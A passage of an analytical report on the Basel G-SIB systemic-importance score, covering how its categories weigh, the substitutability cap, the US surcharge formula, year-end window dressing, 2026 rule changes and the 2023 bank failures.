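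They illustrate the point with simulated scores for 75 banks. The five categories are unrelated to one another and have equal weights, but the spread of the fifth is five times that of the first. In theory, the first category would have a correlation of 0.13 with the total score, and the fifth 0.67, so the ranking would mostly follow the most variable category.

The real categories differ less in spread. Size has a standard deviation of 100 points and complexity has 152. Substitutability has the largest, at 183, but the cap of 500 on the category score reduces it to 124. A bank one standard deviation above average in size therefore gains 20 points on its final score, compared with 30 for complexity and 37 for uncapped substitutability.

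The differences arise because some activities are much more concentrated than others. At the end of 2014, the largest share that any bank had of the sample's total exposures was 4.2%, compared with 8.4% for OTC derivatives, 12.5% for payments and 17.5% for assets under custody. At least half the banks each had less than 0.15% of the custody business.

Because the categories are correlated, one needs more than the standard deviations to work out how much each contributes. The variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) can be divided into five parts, one for each category:

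share of variance = (category's standard deviation ÷ 5) × its correlation with the score ÷ the score's standard deviation.

For size, this is 20 × 0.876 ÷ 105.8, or 16.6%. The table gives the shares for all five categories, calculated from Benoit and colleagues' figures. The last column shows what the shares would be if every category had the same standard deviation.

| Category | Standard deviation | Correlation with score | Share of score variance | Share if equally spread |
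|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 152 | 0.91 | 26.1% | 20.5% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 135 | 0.84 | 21.4% | 19.1% |
| Substitutability, with the cap | 124 | 0.79 | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Interconnectedness | 96 | 0.96 | 17.4% | 22.1% |
| Size | 100 | 0.88 | 16.6% | 20.4% |

Size contributes the least and complexity the most. Without the cap, substitutability would probably contribute the most, about 26%, and size would fall to 15%, assuming the cap doesn't much affect the correlations. The very large banks in the sample differ less in size than in what they do with their assets.

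This calculation divides shared variation roughly evenly among the categories that share it, and other ways of dividing it give very different answers. Size alone predicts 77% of the variance in scores, but it adds at most about half a percent once the other four categories are known, because interconnectedness alone already predicts most of the variance. Neither figure is a fair summary of how much size matters. The 77% doesn't show that size dominates, because by the same measure complexity accounts for 83% and interconnectedness for 92%.

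The criticism about uneven categories is correct but has limited practical importance. In the simulation, the most variable category determined most of the ranking. In the real data, interconnectedness varies the least but has the highest correlation with the score, because it moves closely with the other categories.

### What the cap does

Benoit and colleagues show how much difference the cap on substitutability made to the scores based on end-2014 data.

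| Bank | Score without the cap | Score with the cap | Effect on the surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 629 | 495 | Down from 3.5% to 2.5% |
| Citigroup | 495 | 427 | Down from 2.5% to 2% |
| BNY | 225 | 151 | None |
| State Street | 168 | 148 | None |

The cap changes no other bank's score, because the Committee divides by the sample totals before applying it. The cap reduced JPMorgan Chase's required capital by about €12 billion and Citigroup's by about €5 billion. Together, these reductions equaled 6.6% of the extra capital that the surcharges required of all G-SIBs. A year earlier, when the cap also lowered Deutsche Bank's bucket, it reduced the three banks' required capital by a total of almost €26 billion.

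Benoit and colleagues object that the cap removes a bank's reason to reduce the activity in question. A bank with 17% of the sample's business in a category would not lower its score by cutting its share to 6%, because both count as 5%, and growing to 20% would not raise its score. They add that caps encourage lobbying, since any bank with an unusually high score in one category would like the Committee to cap that category too.

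The objection is reasonable for the few banks above the cap, whose payment and custody services would be hardest to replace. The cap makes the score follow size a little more closely, contrary to what critics of the score might expect, because it limits the influence of the category least correlated with size.

The choice of cap can matter much more than it did in 2015. If the Committee had capped the 20 highest values in all five categories, required capital would have fallen by almost €140 billion, more than half of the total. Most of the fall would have come from large banks' scores shrinking while the bucket thresholds stayed the same, so it is weak evidence on whether the ranking is sensitive to caps.

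### Standardising the categories

Benoit and colleagues propose dividing each category score by its standard deviation before averaging, and dropping the cap. Every category then has the same spread, and the regulator no longer has to decide which categories to cap and at what level.

With end-2014 data, the standardised score picks the same 30 banks as the official list but puts some in different buckets. Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) would each move up a bucket, while HSBC and Morgan Stanley would each move down. Total required capital would rise from €259 billion to €266 billion. With end-2013 data, China Construction Bank would join the list, and Standard Chartered and State Street would leave it.

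These changes matter less than they seem to. All four banks that change buckets in the first comparison were already within 11 points of a threshold. Bank of America, for example, scored 325, and bucket 3 starts at 330. The official thresholds don't fit the new scale, so the economists had to choose their own, which they placed at large gaps between neighbouring banks' scores. HSBC moves down because they set the top threshold at 400, above its score of 342. The method therefore still requires an arbitrary choice of thresholds, even without caps.

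Standardisation itself changes the scores very little. In the working paper, the standardised and official scores have a correlation of 0.999 with the cap in place. Standardising also raises size's share of the variance from 16.6% to 20.4%, so it would be an odd remedy for anyone worried that the score depends too much on size.

Whether the uneven spread is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Benoit and colleagues call it a bias because the Committee meant the categories to count equally. But the Basel scores already have a common unit, the bank's share of worldwide activity, and customers in a concentrated market would have trouble replacing the leading bank. Suppose one of 75 banks has 10% of the custody business and the other 74 share the rest equally. Its category score is about 880 points higher than each of theirs. If it takes over rivals' business until it has 50% of the market,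 the difference grows to about 4,930 points. After standardising, the difference is 8.7 standard deviations in both cases, because the spread grows in proportion to the bank's lead. The bank's standardised score would stay the same even though the bank had become much harder to replace.

Benoit and colleagues also argue that the present method gives banks a stronger incentive to reduce their activity in the more variable categories. This does not follow from the formula, because reducing any category score by 100 points lowers the final score by 20, unless the bank is above the cap. The cost of that reduction may differ between activities, but it does not depend directly on how much the category varies between banks.

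### Which banks size alone would designate

Ranking banks by total exposures and comparing the top of that ranking with the official list would show whether size could replace the score. Gandel reports that the same 29 banks have been on the list since 2023, when Bank of Communications joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left.

The correlation between size and the score gives a rough estimate of how many G-SIBs a list of the largest banks would include. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.87, and the sample has 75 banks. The 29 largest would then include about 23 of the 29 G-SIBs on average, give or take two. With the correlation of 0.81 for all banks, the figure is about 22. A random list of 29 banks would include about 11. Real scores are more skewed than a normal distribution, so the estimate could be off by a few banks. The Basel Committee publishes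 the total exposures of every bank in its main sample, so an exact count is possible.

Most of the disagreement would concern banks near the cut-off of 130. At the end of 2014, 11 of the 30 G-SIBs scored 180 or less, which put them within about 50 points of the cut-off, and predictions of the score from size are typically off by 50 points. But any reasonable method would designate JPMorgan Chase and HSBC.

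The new entrants would probably be large lenders with mainly domestic business. China has 19 banks in the Committee's end-2024 sample, but only five are G-SIBs. Several of the others have big balance sheets but do relatively little cross-border business or custody work, so they would rank higher if those activities were ignored.

Supervisors could instead keep the cut-off of 130 and apply it to the size score. At the end-2024 total of €112 trillion, a bank would need total exposures of about €1,460 billion to be a G-SIB. This rule could produce a longer or shorter list than the current one, because the Committee chose 130 for the average of five categories, not for size alone.

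State Street and BNY would be far below that level, because both have balance sheets well under €500 billion. They are on the list because of the services they provide to other institutions. The table uses Benoit and colleagues' scores for the end of 2014.

| | State Street | BNY |
|---|---|---|
| G-SIB score | 148 | 151 |
| Points from substitutability | 100 | 100 |
| Points from the other four categories | 48 | 51 |
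| Average score in those four categories | 60 | 64 |

Two-thirds of each bank's points come from a single category, even after the cap reduces its contribution. If the score consisted only of the other four categories, both banks would have less than half the points they need to be G-SIBs. Both are still in the lowest G-SIB bucket in the 2026 list that Portfolio published.

Scoring banks on size alone would also change the surcharges of those that stay on the list. ICBC is the largest bank in the world by assets, but its G-SIB score at the end of 2014 was the 12th highest, behind those of much smaller banks such as Credit Suisse and Morgan Stanley. No bank had a size score above 421 that year, so with unchanged thresholds bucket 4 would have been empty. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, which were in that bucket, would have had lower surcharges.

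Whether the score has become a proxy for size depends on how much it matters that size alone would misclassify some banks. Ranking banks by size would probably keep about four-fifths of the list, which is a lot for a single figure available from any bank's accounts. But it would systematically miss banks that provide services to the rest of the system without holding many assets, and the Committee needed a substitutability category to capture those banks.

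### Why new weights change so little

The overlap between the categories also explains why economists who propose new weights, such as those based on ΔCoVaR, end up with nearly the same list of G-SIBs. Moving weight from one category to another changes a bank's score by

weight moved × (score in the category that gains weight − score in the category that loses it).

If a bank has a size score of 220 and a complexity score of 200, moving 10 percentage points of weight from complexity to size raises its total by 0.1 × 20, or two points. Most large banks' own scores are fairly similar across most categories compared with the differences between banks, so even a big change in the weights tends to leave the banks in the same order.

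Suppose we standardise the five categories and raise the weight of size from 20% to 60%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Busch and colleagues' correlations imply that the new score would have a correlation of 0.97 with an equally weighted one. If the categories were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.71.

This makes the weights seem less important than the long arguments about them suggest, but it also makes the right weights hard to estimate from data. A few unusual banks can determine the estimates. For example, including the three Chinese banks reduced the ΔCoVaR-based weight for size from 27% to zero.

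Banks with uneven profiles are the exception. A custodian with a substitutability score of 500, a size score of 50 and a total of 148 would lose 45 points if 10 percentage points of weight moved from substitutability to size. Its total would fall to 103, and it would no longer be a G-SIB. Such cases barely affect a correlation calculated over 75 banks. A score that dropped substitutability and gave the other four categories 25% each would still have a correlation of 0.985 with the equally weighted five-category score, but on the 2014 figures State Street and BNY would both have left the list.

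## Whether changes in the score reflect changes in risk

A score that ranks banks well in a given year can still change from year to year for reasons other than a change in risk, and a bank's surcharge follows those changes. The Federal Reserve gives American banks two scores each, which makes an unusual test possible. Between 2016 and 2023, the average G-SIB score of the eight American G-SIBs stayed roughly flat, while their average US surcharge score rose considerably.

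### How the two formulas treat growth

The Federal Reserve uses the G-SIB score to decide which American banks are G-SIBs. Each G-SIB then calculates one surcharge from that score and another from its US surcharge score. The higher surcharge applies under federal regulation (eCFR, *GSIB surcharge*). The US surcharge is higher for six of the eight banks, and the gap between the two surcharges is the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

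The US surcharge score replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, which is the money a bank has borrowed in wholesale markets for a year or less, divided by its risk-weighted assets. For the other four categories, the formula multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by coefficients that the Federal Reserve fixed in 2015. If the coefficient for total exposures were 0.04 points per billion dollars, a bank with exposures of $2,500 billion would get 100 points for size, and 110 if it grew by 10%, whatever other banks did.

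The first three columns of figures below are averages for the eight banks, taken from *The Rising Tide of Safe Assets and Large Bank Capital Requirements* (Campbell and Tong, 2025). The last column shows what the 2024 figures would become if every bank in the world grew by 10% in every respect.

| Category | End 2016 | End 2019 | End 2024 | After 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 76 | 80 | 103 | 113 |
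| Interconnectedness | 81 | 85 | 109 | 120 |
| Complexity | 103 | 91 | 95 | 105 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 68 | 72 | 88 | 97 |
| Short-term wholesale funding | 145 | 141 | 161 | 161 |
| US surcharge score | 472 | 471 | 556 | 596 |

If every bank grew by 10% in a year, the Basel score would not change, because it measures each bank relative to the others. The US surcharge score would rise by 7% rather than 10%, because the funding category is a ratio whose two parts would grow equally. The surcharge starts at 1% for a score of 130 and rises by half a percentage point for every additional 100 points. A second year of 10% growth would take the average bank's score to 639 and raise its surcharge from 3% to 3.5%, even though its position relative to the world's other banks would not have changed.

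The Federal Reserve foresaw in 2015 that economic growth could unduly raise the scores, and it promised to review the coefficients periodically to prevent this. The Basel formula has the opposite weakness, because its scores would not reflect the extra damage that failures could do if large banks as a group outgrew the economy.

### Treasury bonds, bank reserves and the rise since 2019

Campbell and Tong attribute the whole rise in the average score to growth in the supply of safe assets, meaning US Treasury debt and the reserves that banks hold at the Federal Reserve. They work for the Financial Services Forum, the trade association of the eight banks subject to the US surcharge. Their employer benefits from the conclusion that the scores exaggerate the growth in risk, though the data they use are public.

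Banks hold some of these assets themselves, which raises their size scores directly. The assets also affect scores indirectly. When investors own more Treasury bonds, they buy more derivatives from banks to hedge against changes in interest rates. Money market funds lend spare cash to banks overnight, and the banks place it at the Federal Reserve. This raises the funding ratio because the bank's borrowing grows but its risk-weighted assets don't, since reserves have a risk weight of zero.

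To measure the connection, Campbell and Tong used 33 quarters of data, from the end of 2016 to the end of 2024, and fitted the equation

category score = a constant for each bank + b × reserves + c × Treasury debt.

They then used it to estimate what the average score would have been at the end of 2024 if, from early 2020 on, the supply of safe assets had developed differently.

| Reserves | Treasury debt | Estimated average score |
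|---|---|---|
| No growth | No growth | About 470 |
| Actual growth | No growth | About 500 |
| No growth | Growth at the pre-pandemic rate | About 500 |
| No growth | Actual growth | About 540 |

On these estimates, the pandemic response accounts for about 60% of the rise, and ordinary government borrowing accounts for the rest. If nothing changes, official projections of debt and reserves imply a further rise of 100 to 120 points by 2035.

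Two series that both trend upwards can look related when they aren't. Campbell and Tong guard against this with cointegration tests, which check whether the gap between the series keeps returning to a stable level. The average score passes easily. But the tests can't separate safe assets from anything else that grew at the same time, such as deposits, prices or the economy, and the equation includes none of these. Campbell and Tong themselves describe safe assets as a proxy for the scale of the financial system. The entire rise also happened after 2019, much of it around a single jump in 2020, so the data effectively cover only one episode.

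The equation also explains individual banks' scores much less well than the average score. After allowing for permanent differences between banks, reserves and Treasury debt account for 56% of the variation in size scores but only 17% of the variation in funding scores. They have no significant relation to complexity scores.

A simpler argument supports Campbell and Tong's view that the score has risen too fast. The four categories measured in dollars added up to 328 points at the end of 2016 and 395 at the end of 2024, a rise of 20%. US nominal GDP grew by more than half over the same period, so these banks' activities shrank relative to the economy. Some of that relative decline is due to Wells Fargo, one of the eight banks, whose assets regulators capped from 2018.

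Growth in safe assets may still raise the damage from a failure. Campbell and Tong argue that safe, liquid assets should reduce systemic risk. That is reasonable for the chance of failure, but the score is meant to measure the damage. If a bank took in another $500 billion of deposits and kept it as reserves, its creditors would lose little in a failure, but a sudden closure would cut more households and companies off from their money. In the size category, the formula gives a dollar of reserves the same weight as a dollar of risky loans. That weight is probably too high, but it should be above zero.

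### A common trend is different from size

Campbell and Tong also find that a single factor, the first principal component, captures 63.1% of the variation in 40 series (five categories for each of eight banks). They interpret this factor as balance-sheet size because it fits the size category best, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98. They conclude that bank size alone drives roughly 65% of the variability in the indicators.

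The factor fits the other categories almost as well, with an R² of at least 0.87 for each, but these figures are too high to describe changes over time. If the series were standardised first, as is usual, the average R² across all 40 would have to equal the factor's share of the variation, 63%. The figure for complexity is especially hard to believe, because the factor closely follows reserves and Treasury debt, with an R² of 0.96, while complexity has no significant relation to them. The high figures probably include the permanent gaps between large and small banks, which a separate constant for each bank explains by itself. If so, the size category's small lead is weak evidence that the factor is size.

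Even a perfect match over time would be little evidence of how banks rank. If a custodian and a mortgage lender both grew by 5% a year, one factor would account for all the movement in their scores, even though they do entirely different kinds of business. Across banks, the category closest to the common factor was interconnectedness. Campbell and Tong's result over time mainly reflects the fact that the American formula adds up dollar amounts, most of which rose together.

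### Shrinking before the year-end

Most indicators describe a bank on the last day of the year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking briefly. If the invented bank scored at the start of this report had received 232 instead of 242, losing three points would move it down a bucket and reduce its surcharge by 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, or €3.5 billion. It could lose those points by cutting its OTC derivatives by €3.2 trillion, about 13%, partly by cancelling contracts that offset each other.

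*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025) compared G-SIBs with other banks around the world. At year-end, G-SIBs cut the exposures that count towards the surcharge about twice as much as other banks did, then reversed the cuts early the next year. This pattern, which economists call window dressing, was strongest among banks that were near a bucket threshold or had a high surcharge. Earlier studies of window dressing include those by Behn and co-authors and by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik.

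Other banks also shrink at year-end, so the surcharge can't explain all of the G-SIBs' reduction. If other banks cut their exposures by 2% and G-SIBs by 4%, at most about half of the G-SIBs' cut is a response to the surcharge. The rest might reflect quieter markets or other requirements that use year-end figures. The effect on scores also depends on the formula. If every bank in the sample shrank by 4% on 31 December, no G-SIB score would change, but the average US surcharge score would fall by about 16 points because it is based on dollar amounts rather than shares of the sample total.

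Risk.net's *G-Sib regime* describes American banks cutting one or more indicators each December and expanding again in January. Derivatives account for most of the reduction, according to *How US G-Sibs shrink down at year-end*. In *GSIB scores and window dressing*, the Financial Services Forum, a trade association, disputes the charge and argues for comparing percentage changes in scores, because G-SIBs have larger scores to begin with. This is a fair point about method, since a 5% cut takes 30 points off a score of 600 but only 5 points off a score of 100. Comparing points would therefore suggest more window dressing at the bigger bank even if both banks cut by the same percentage. But the size of a bank's score would not explain why the cuts are deepest near the thresholds.

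Campbell and Tong's own data contain a hint of the same behaviour. The average complexity score in one quarter is almost unrelated to its value one, two or three quarters earlier (correlations between −0.12 and 0.09), but its correlation with the same quarter a year earlier is 0.55. Complexity, the category that includes OTC derivatives and trading securities, therefore has a yearly cycle. The cycle alone doesn't prove that banks are managing their scores, since their clients may also trade less in December.

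However, *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, by Federal Reserve economists Migueis and Peirce (2025), found only limited evidence that G-SIBs manage their activities to avoid higher surcharges. International banks close to a threshold had slower growth in three indicators: liabilities to other financial firms, underwriting, and trading and available-for-sale securities. In the American sample, the paper found some such association for trading and available-for-sale securities and for short-term wholesale funding. Underwriting is measured as a total for the whole year, so a bank can't lower it much in the last week of December, and slower growth there would be a real reduction in activity.

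If banks trimmed their balance sheets by the same percentage every December, their scores would be too low, but changes in the scores would still be accurate. Those changes become misleading when a bank trims by a larger percentage than before, as it might when it approaches a threshold. Changes in the score also have the greatest effect on a bank's capital near a threshold.

### Whether designation made banks smaller for good

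The surcharge is supposed to encourage banks to reduce their systemic importance, so a falling score could be a sign of success. *Playing it safe* (2019), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, looked for this effect by comparing G-SIBs with other large banks before the financial crisis, just after it, and between 2012 and 2017, when the new rules were in place or on their way.

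G-SIBs were already growing more slowly than other banks after the crisis, and the gap widened from 2012. They also cut their securities holdings and their unsecured borrowing from other banks more than other banks did. Their lending changed about as much as other banks' lending, but Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), whom Campbell and Tong cite, estimated that raising an American bank's surcharge by one percentage point would reduce its lending by 4%. Their data covered corporate loans, so a shift from companies to other borrowers could reconcile the two results.

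Window dressing is unlikely to explain several years of slower growth. If a bank trims its balance sheet by 4% every December, the trimming lowers its measured year-end growth only in the first year. To keep lowering measured growth, the bank would have to trim a larger percentage each year.

It is harder to show that the surcharge caused this. Banks that had run into trouble in the crisis had other reasons to shrink, and central banks' bond purchases may have affected G-SIBs differently from other banks. The BIS economists therefore also compared American and European G-SIBs, because only the American formula penalises short-term wholesale funding. American G-SIBs reduced their reliance on this funding by about 7 percentage points more than European ones after 2012.

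This is the study's best evidence that banks respond to what a formula measures. But the Federal Reserve finalised its formula only in 2015, so some of the decline either came from banks acting in advance or had another cause. The penalty also didn't stop the funding category from rising after 2019, from an average of 141 points to 161.

A bank's G-SIB score may also fall only because other banks have grown. To check this, the BIS economists replaced the Basel sample total with other denominators. G-SIBs' importance relative to the sample's 2013 total first rose, then levelled off after 2014 and later fell. It declined when they adjusted for growth in world GDP, bank assets or all financial assets. The conclusion that G-SIBs became less important up to 2017 therefore doesn't depend on the Basel formula's use of shares, though it still relies on the formula's indicators.

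The economists add that G-SIBs' SRISK fell by about 17% from 2013 to 2017. This is weaker support because the surcharge lowers SRISK by making banks hold more equity.

### Changes under way at the end of 2026

The Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 to lower its coefficients once and then adjust them every year for inflation and real economic growth. PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks* describes the first step as dividing them by 1.2. In Campbell and Tong's averages, this would lower the four dollar-based categories from 395 points to 329, cancelling almost all the growth since the end of 2019, when they stood at 328. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* objects that the cut makes up for only part of the growth since 2015.

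Annual indexing would avoid the main weakness of both current formulas. If GDP and every bank grew by 5%, no score would change. If every bank grew by 10% instead, the dollar-based categories would rise by about 4.8%, but the Basel score would still not change. Indexing would not remove the effect that concerns Campbell and Tong, however. In 2020, American GDP fell while emergency measures expanded banks' balance sheets, so an indexed score would still have jumped.

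According to the Federal Reserve, the proposal would also stop dividing wholesale funding by risk-weighted assets, and would reduce the funding category from an average of over 30% of total scores to about 20%. At present, a bank can lower its ratio by taking on riskier assets, which makes little sense. But removing the denominator would tie the American score more closely to size. Suppose one bank has $300 billion of wholesale funding and $1,800 billion of risk-weighted assets, while another has $150 billion and $400 billion. The second depends more on wholesale funding, but the first would get the higher score. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that some large banks object that the change is unfair to institutions with a big deposit base.

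Both regulators want to make window dressing harder by averaging some indicators over time. Suppose a bank cuts its derivatives by 13% for the last two weeks of December. A year-end figure falls by 13%, an average of four quarter-ends by about 3%, an average of twelve month-ends by about 1%, and a daily average by 0.5%. The bank could defeat quarter-end averaging by repeating the cut every quarter, so daily data are the strongest remedy. The Basel Committee preferred daily data when it consulted banks, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. When averaging takes effect, it may raise the scores of the banks that trimmed most, without any change in the risk they pose.

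The Basel Committee published its final amendments on window dressing on 16 October 2026, together with a consultation on the scoring method (BIS, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). Its oversight body had asked in March for a review of the method's governance and transparency (BIS, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). Walker (2026) calculated in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the reporting threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from supplying data. Researchers would then have fewer banks near the bottom of the range to compare with G-SIBs.

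The American changes were still pending on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to finalise them shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). Portfolio reports that bankers expect few changes to the text. Until the new rule takes effect, the 2015 coefficients remain in force, and American surcharges can keep rising with the dollar size of the banking system.

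## The bank failures of 2023 as a test of the score

In March 2023, American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank, and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse. First Republic Bank failed on 1 May. The four banks had total assets of more than $1 trillion, according to BIS's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026). Credit Suisse was a G-SIB and SVB was far below the cut-off, yet governments intervened in both cases.

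### Credit Suisse

The Financial Stability Board's *2022 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2022), the last before the takeover, used data for the end of 2021. It placed Credit Suisse in bucket 1, which meant a score between 130 and 229 and a surcharge of 1%. S&P Global (2022) reported that the bank's score had fallen by more than 100 points since 2014. A troubled bank that sells businesses can lower its score and surcharge just as it becomes more likely to fail.

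Customers withdrew up to CHF 12–15 billion a day in the first half of October 2022. The withdrawals then slowed, but a second run began in the week after SVB failed. The table shows the support that the government and the Swiss National Bank (SNB) offered, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

| Support | Maximum (CHF bn) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SNB emergency and short-term loans | 50 | Against collateral |
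| Further SNB loans to Credit Suisse and UBS | 100 | No collateral, but priority in bankruptcy |
| SNB loans to Credit Suisse with a public backstop | 100 | Government guarantee |
| Government guarantee to UBS for losses on some Credit Suisse assets | 9 | After UBS had borne the first 5 |

These amounts are upper limits and do not represent actual losses. Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August. Investors did lose money, as Credit Suisse's shareholders received only CHF 3 billion in UBS shares, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to write off CHF 16 billion of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis.

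FINMA had also prepared a resolution, the procedure that regulators designed after 2008 for failing G-SIBs. It would have wiped out the shareholders and converted more than CHF 50 billion of debt into new shares, a step called a bail-in. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday 20 March with core equity of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require.

The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in so soon after the American failures would cause further trouble in Switzerland and abroad. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). But most of the foreign authorities and private institutions that a Swiss expert group interviewed considered the risk of a financial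 crisis much less serious than the SNB and the finance ministry did. Thirteen large investors told the Financial Stability Board that the market had mostly expected a resolution, and they saw the failure as specific to Credit Suisse. The Board, which was not a neutral judge because it had designed the resolution framework, found the likely effect of a bail-in difficult to assess afterwards but concluded that the framework was sound.

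This dispute is weak evidence about the G-SIB score, because both sides wanted to keep the bank running. The authorities considered a merger, a resolution and nationalisation, and rejected nationalisation early on. The case is consistent with a score above 130, but it cannot show whether Credit Suisse belonged in bucket 1 or bucket 3. It also isn't independent evidence, since the authorities had spent years planning for the bank's failure because it was a G-SIB.

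The bond write-off did cause one spillover. It alarmed investors in similar bonds, and authorities including the Bank of England and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued statements to reassure them. But this resulted from the rescue's terms, and a different rescue might have avoided it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had assets of $209 billion at the end of 2022 and was the 16th largest bank in the United States, according to Rosengren and Comati (2026). That is about €195 billion, which would give a size score of 17 using the end-2024 sample total. Including its unused credit lines would raise the score slightly, but not close to 130.

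*The Fall of Silicon Valley Bank* (Donohue, Feierstein and Crane, 2023) calculated SVB's score with the US surcharge formula instead. The score was significantly higher than those of the other banks in the Federal Reserve's Category IV, which mostly had assets of $100–250 billion. The main reason was short-term wholesale funding, which in the formula includes some deposits from customers like SVB's, who were largely technology companies and their investors. SVB had several times as much of this funding as the others, while its risk-weighted assets were only about 75% of the group's average.

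SVB therefore stood out among banks of its size under the American formula, though largely because of a feature that made a run more likely. It is less clear whether that feature also made SVB's failure more damaging. The score did not affect the Federal Reserve's classification of SVB as a Category IV bank, which depended only on total assets.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after (Curti and Gerlach, 2024). California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March. Over 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. At first the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protected only insured deposits in full and promised uninsured depositors a partial payment within a week.

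Two days later, the authorities invoked the systemic-risk exception for SVB and Signature. American law normally requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank. The exception lets it protect all depositors if the cheapest way would seriously harm the economy or the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. The FDIC put the cost of protecting SVB's uninsured deposits at $14.2 billion, which it recovers from other banks.

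The authorities wanted to stop the run from spreading to uninsured deposits at other banks. According to the Financial Stability Board, their decision depended less on the failed banks' size than on how closely other banks' business or funding models resembled theirs. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged in its review that the failure had systemic consequences its rules for classifying banks had not anticipated.

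### How much damage SVB's failure did

SVB's failure would count against the G-SIB score only if its impact was large, and some evidence suggests that it was. On the day SVB closed, depositors withdrew $10 billion from Signature and $25 billion from First Republic. First Republic lost another $40 billion the following Monday, after the authorities had announced the exception. *SVB and Beyond* (Acharya, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) reports that American banks as a whole lost $312 billion of deposits in March and increased their borrowing by over $400 billion, mostly from the Federal Reserve. The 25 largest banks, however, gained deposits.

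However, rising interest rates had already caused heavy losses at many of these banks, and some might have faced a run even if SVB had survived. Acharya and colleagues compare SVB's failure to lightning striking a forest after a drought. If many banks were already vulnerable, the damage that followed SVB's failure is weak evidence of how systemically important SVB itself was.

First Republic, which failed seven weeks after SVB, was slightly larger, with about $230 billion in assets, and 68% of its deposits were uninsured. The authorities did not invoke the exception for it. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank and took over all its deposits, so its depositors, like SVB's, lost no money. By then, however, banks could borrow from a new Federal Reserve programme, and the worst of the panic had passed. Two banks with similar size scores thus seemed to pose quite different dangers, mainly because of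 when they failed.

The decision to intervene is also weak evidence of a large impact, because officials may reasonably act against a small chance of disaster. Suppose protecting SVB's depositors costs $14 billion and a wider panic would cost $500 billion. Protecting them is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a panic by more than about 3 percentage points.

The British response shows that an intervention may be weak evidence of a bank's importance. SVB's UK subsidiary had assets of only £11.6 billion, equivalent to a size score of about 1, and the Bank of England considered none of its functions critical to the UK financial system. The Bank of England planned to put the subsidiary into ordinary insolvency, but then used its resolution powers to sell it to HSBC for £1. The sale kept accounts open for a concentrated group of technology companies and helped maintain public confidence.

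SVB's failure probably did more damage than a score of about 17 would suggest, but much of that damage depended on the condition of other banks. The G-SIB score could not have reflected their condition, because it uses only the amounts each bank reports about its own business.

### Many small banks with the same exposure

Acharya and colleagues ask why the authorities treated banks like SVB "as systemic in death but not in life". One answer is that similar banks can be dangerous as a group even if none of them is dangerous alone.

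Suppose twenty banks each have 0.2% of the sample total in every indicator, so each has a score of 20. Suppose also that each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, more than one failure in the same year is unlikely. If they all hold the same bonds, fund them with the same kind of deposits and fail only when interest rates rise sharply, all twenty fail together about once in a hundred years. The average number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases.

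Twenty banks can do much more damage by failing together than by failing separately, because a healthy competitor can buy one failed bank, but after twenty failures most of the likely buyers are gone. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of banks that fail in the same year, so that one failure does 1 unit of damage and twenty do 400. The expected damage is then about 0.24 units a year if the banks fail independently and 4 if they fail together, or 17 times as much. Each bank's score is 20 in both cases. If the twenty merged, the new bank would have a score of 400 and a surcharge of 2%, but separately they have no surcharge.

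In 2023, three things linked the American banks:

1. Rising interest rates reduced the value of bonds and fixed-rate loans at many banks at once. By the third quarter of 2022, unrealised losses on securities were close to $700 billion for all insured banks, compared with a peak of less than $85 billion when rates rose in 2017–19.
2. Nearly half of all deposits were uninsured, so their owners had a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.
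3. SVB's bond sale drew attention to those losses, and depositors began to suspect other banks that looked similar.

None of this requires banks to owe each other money, which is what the interconnectedness indicators mostly measure. The complexity category would also have missed many of the bonds, because its securities indicator counts only trading and available-for-sale securities. SVB had 43% of its assets in securities that it classified as held to maturity.

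Adding up the scores of the failed banks would not solve the problem. SVB, Signature and First Republic had combined assets of $549 billion, which would give a single bank a size score of about 46, far below the G-SIB cutoff of 130. The authorities were worried about the much larger number of banks that had not yet failed. The Office of Financial Research (2023), part of the US Treasury, describes the intervention as containing risks that could have spread to "similarly situated banks".

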